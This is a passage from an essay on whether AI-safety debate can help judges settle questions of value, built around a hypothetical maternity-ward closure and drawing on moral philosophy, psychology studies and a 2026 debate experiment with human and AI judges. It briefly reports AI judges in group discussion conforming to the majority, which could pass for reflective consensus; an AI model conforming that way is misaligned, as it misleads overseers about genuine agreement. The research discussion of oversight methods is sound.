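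People may also have reasons that no argument about a single case can address. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on years of fieldwork in Madagascar, where people expect incest to make crops fail and canoes overturn, even if the couple did not know they were related. When the anthropologists asked why, people gave many answers but no single sufficient one. Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest seems to threaten kinship itself, and with it the idea that any social rule is binding. They think the American students may have sensed something similar. Royzman and colleagues' third study offers some support. Of the further reasons given by students who thought that breaking a moral rule is inherently wrong, 71% concerned broad harmful consequences.

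Someone in Damariscotta might likewise feel that a town should be a place where children are born. Even if Alice showed that every woman would reach Brunswick safely, the objection would remain, because it isn't about the women's journeys. Bob could state the objection in a sentence, but it contains no smaller claim for the judge to check. The judge would just have to decide how much it matters.

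### When giving reasons changes the preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that writing down reasons can make people's judgments agree less with those of experts. They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who simply tasted and rated the jams.

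The psychologists proposed that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. A student may notice that a jam is lumpy and mark it down, although lumps had not bothered them before. Attending to such details makes their judgment worse, just as Polanyi's pianist plays worse when he attends to his fingers.

The experts are a questionable standard, since a student who prefers the jam the experts rank last has not made a mistake. The experiment is also small, and choosing a jam matters less than deciding about a maternity ward. But the experiment raises a problem for anyone who wants to know what people would choose after reflection. The students who listed reasons had reflected more, but their new preferences were not obviously more truly theirs. In a debate, the reasons would come from opponents trying to win. The length of a drive is easier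 to convey than the comfort of giving birth among people one knows, so a debate may push the judge towards whatever the debaters can measure.

One precaution is to ask the judge's preference before the debate, just after it and a month later. If the third answer matches the first, the arguments probably had only a passing effect. If it matches the second, the arguments may have had a lasting effect, though repeated advertising can have one too.

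### Whether a reason counts the same way everywhere

Philosophers also disagree about whether there are general principles that moral verdicts should follow. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy argues that it is no reason at all if they stole the book from a library.

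Dancy's critics reply that the example shows only that the principle was too simple, and that "return what you borrow to its rightful owner" handles both cases. Dancy expects any revised principle to have exceptions too. Critics such as Brad Hooker add that people need principles to trust one another. A lender wants to know that the borrower regards a promise as a reason to pay, rather than considering the whole situation afresh when the debt falls due.

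If the critics are right, a moral argument can take the form that debate handles best: acts of a certain kind are wrong, this act is of that kind, so it is wrong. An opponent can attack either premise. Debate is harder when two principles conflict. "Do not put mothers at avoidable risk" and "do not leave a county without a maternity ward" may both be sound, but neither principle settles which should take priority in Damariscotta, so a judge who accepts both still has to weigh them.

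Particularism is a bigger problem for decomposition than for debate. A worker who sees only the question "Is an extra half hour's drive a serious cost?" cannot answer it if the answer depends on the rest of the case. The drive might matter little to a woman who wanted to give birth in a larger hospital anyway, and a great deal to one whose last labour took forty minutes. In a debate, an opponent can bring up any fact that changes the weight of a reason, and the judge can assess the reason as it applies to this ward. But the judge can't assume that a reason has the same weight it had in an earlier decision, so a long record of similar cases is less useful than it would be if principles held everywhere.

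In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people compare their principles with their considered judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium, a term Irving and Askell borrowed for the answer a person would give once their limitations were gone. For Rawls, a judgment is justified because it fits with a person's other judgments and principles.

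No short argument can establish a fit of that kind, since it involves everything the person believes about right and wrong, but two sentences can be enough to show a misfit, just as one counterexample can refute a claim about all maps. If a trustee says that no family should have to drive an hour to give birth, Bob can ask why she voted last year to close a clinic when the closure left other families with the same drive. Debate is well suited to finding such conflicts.

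Pointing out a conflict between someone's judgments doesn't show which one to give up. Two of the students in Royzman and colleagues' last interviews faced the same contradiction, and one dropped her verdict while the other dropped her principle. Both became consistent, and nothing further in the argument showed that either had chosen wrongly. The trustee could likewise decide either that the ward should close or that the clinic should have stayed open. Debaters who know her well could predict which she would choose and select which conflict to raise accordingly.

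### Agreeing without a shared theory

People often settle questions of value without resolving any of this. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how judges on the same court often agree on how to decide a case, and even on a modest reason for the decision, while disagreeing about the deeper theory behind it. Sunstein thought leaving the theory unstated was often good because it lets people with different fundamental beliefs live under the same decisions.

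Suppose one trustee thinks that every county owes its residents a place to give birth, and another wants whatever leads to the fewest injuries. Both might agree to keep the ward open until an ambulance with a midwife is based in the town, and the debate can then stop. Irving and Askell similarly recommended that where people disagree, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the question to further human deliberation. They also believed that doing nothing is usually available as a safe fallback. That fallback suits a decision about releasing a new AI system better than a decision about a hospital ward that can't find enough doctors to keep running.

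This reduces what a judge has to check, because the argument only needs to go as deep as the disagreement. But it also gives the losing debater a reason to push the argument deeper. If Bob opposes the ambulance plan, he can ask the trustees whether they accept it because of the county's duty or because of the number of injuries. They may then stop agreeing, even though nobody has found a fault in the plan. Judges would need a rule that an objection to a theory counts only if it changes the verdict.

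The agreement also gives an AI system little guidance about the next case. A model trained on the ambulance decision would learn that both trustees approved it, but not what to recommend in a county where keeping a ward open clearly leads to more injuries. The first trustee would still want to keep the ward open there, but the second would not. The examples fit more than one rule, as with the huskies on snow, and here both rules belong to people whose values the model should respect.

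### Judges who already hold a view

Judges usually already have an opinion when they come to a question of value. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who start with a mistaken belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment. About half of these people held the correct general view of their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist.

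In the main version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer and the person could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

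The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. These judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that left them choosing at random would have produced about half of the improvement. Their final accuracy was equivalent to 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 11. Combining several judges' answers and giving more weight to confident ones worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not add a significant improvement.

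Results for AI judges varied by model. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or false general view. With a false view, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Since the researchers told the models both to keep to a viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, the experiment partly measures how each model handles conflicting instructions.

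When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. On a question of value, such conformity could be mistaken for a consensus reached through reflection.

All 100 questions were factual. The researchers had considered the subjects on which people hold the strongest views, such as divisive political issues, but these often have no agreed answer, so a debate might change people's minds without anyone being able to tell whether their judgment had improved. The experiment therefore supports using debate to correct the factual beliefs behind a value judgment, such as a trustee's mistaken idea of how long the drive to Brunswick takes. It provides no evidence about whether debate improves the value judgment itself once the facts are right.

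Irving and Askell suggested a way to study that without knowing the right answers. Bertrand and Mullainathan had earlier sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Employers replied to the two groups at different rates. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Researchers could therefore test whether a few steps of debate shrink the gap.

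Researchers could run a similar test on the ward closure by telling one group of trustees that it would happen in their own town and another group that it would happen in a town they had never visited. If debate brought the two groups' answers closer together, it would probably have removed a bias that the trustees themselves would reject. But a trustee who thought an hour's drive in labour did not matter in any town would still pass, because they would give the same answer for both towns.
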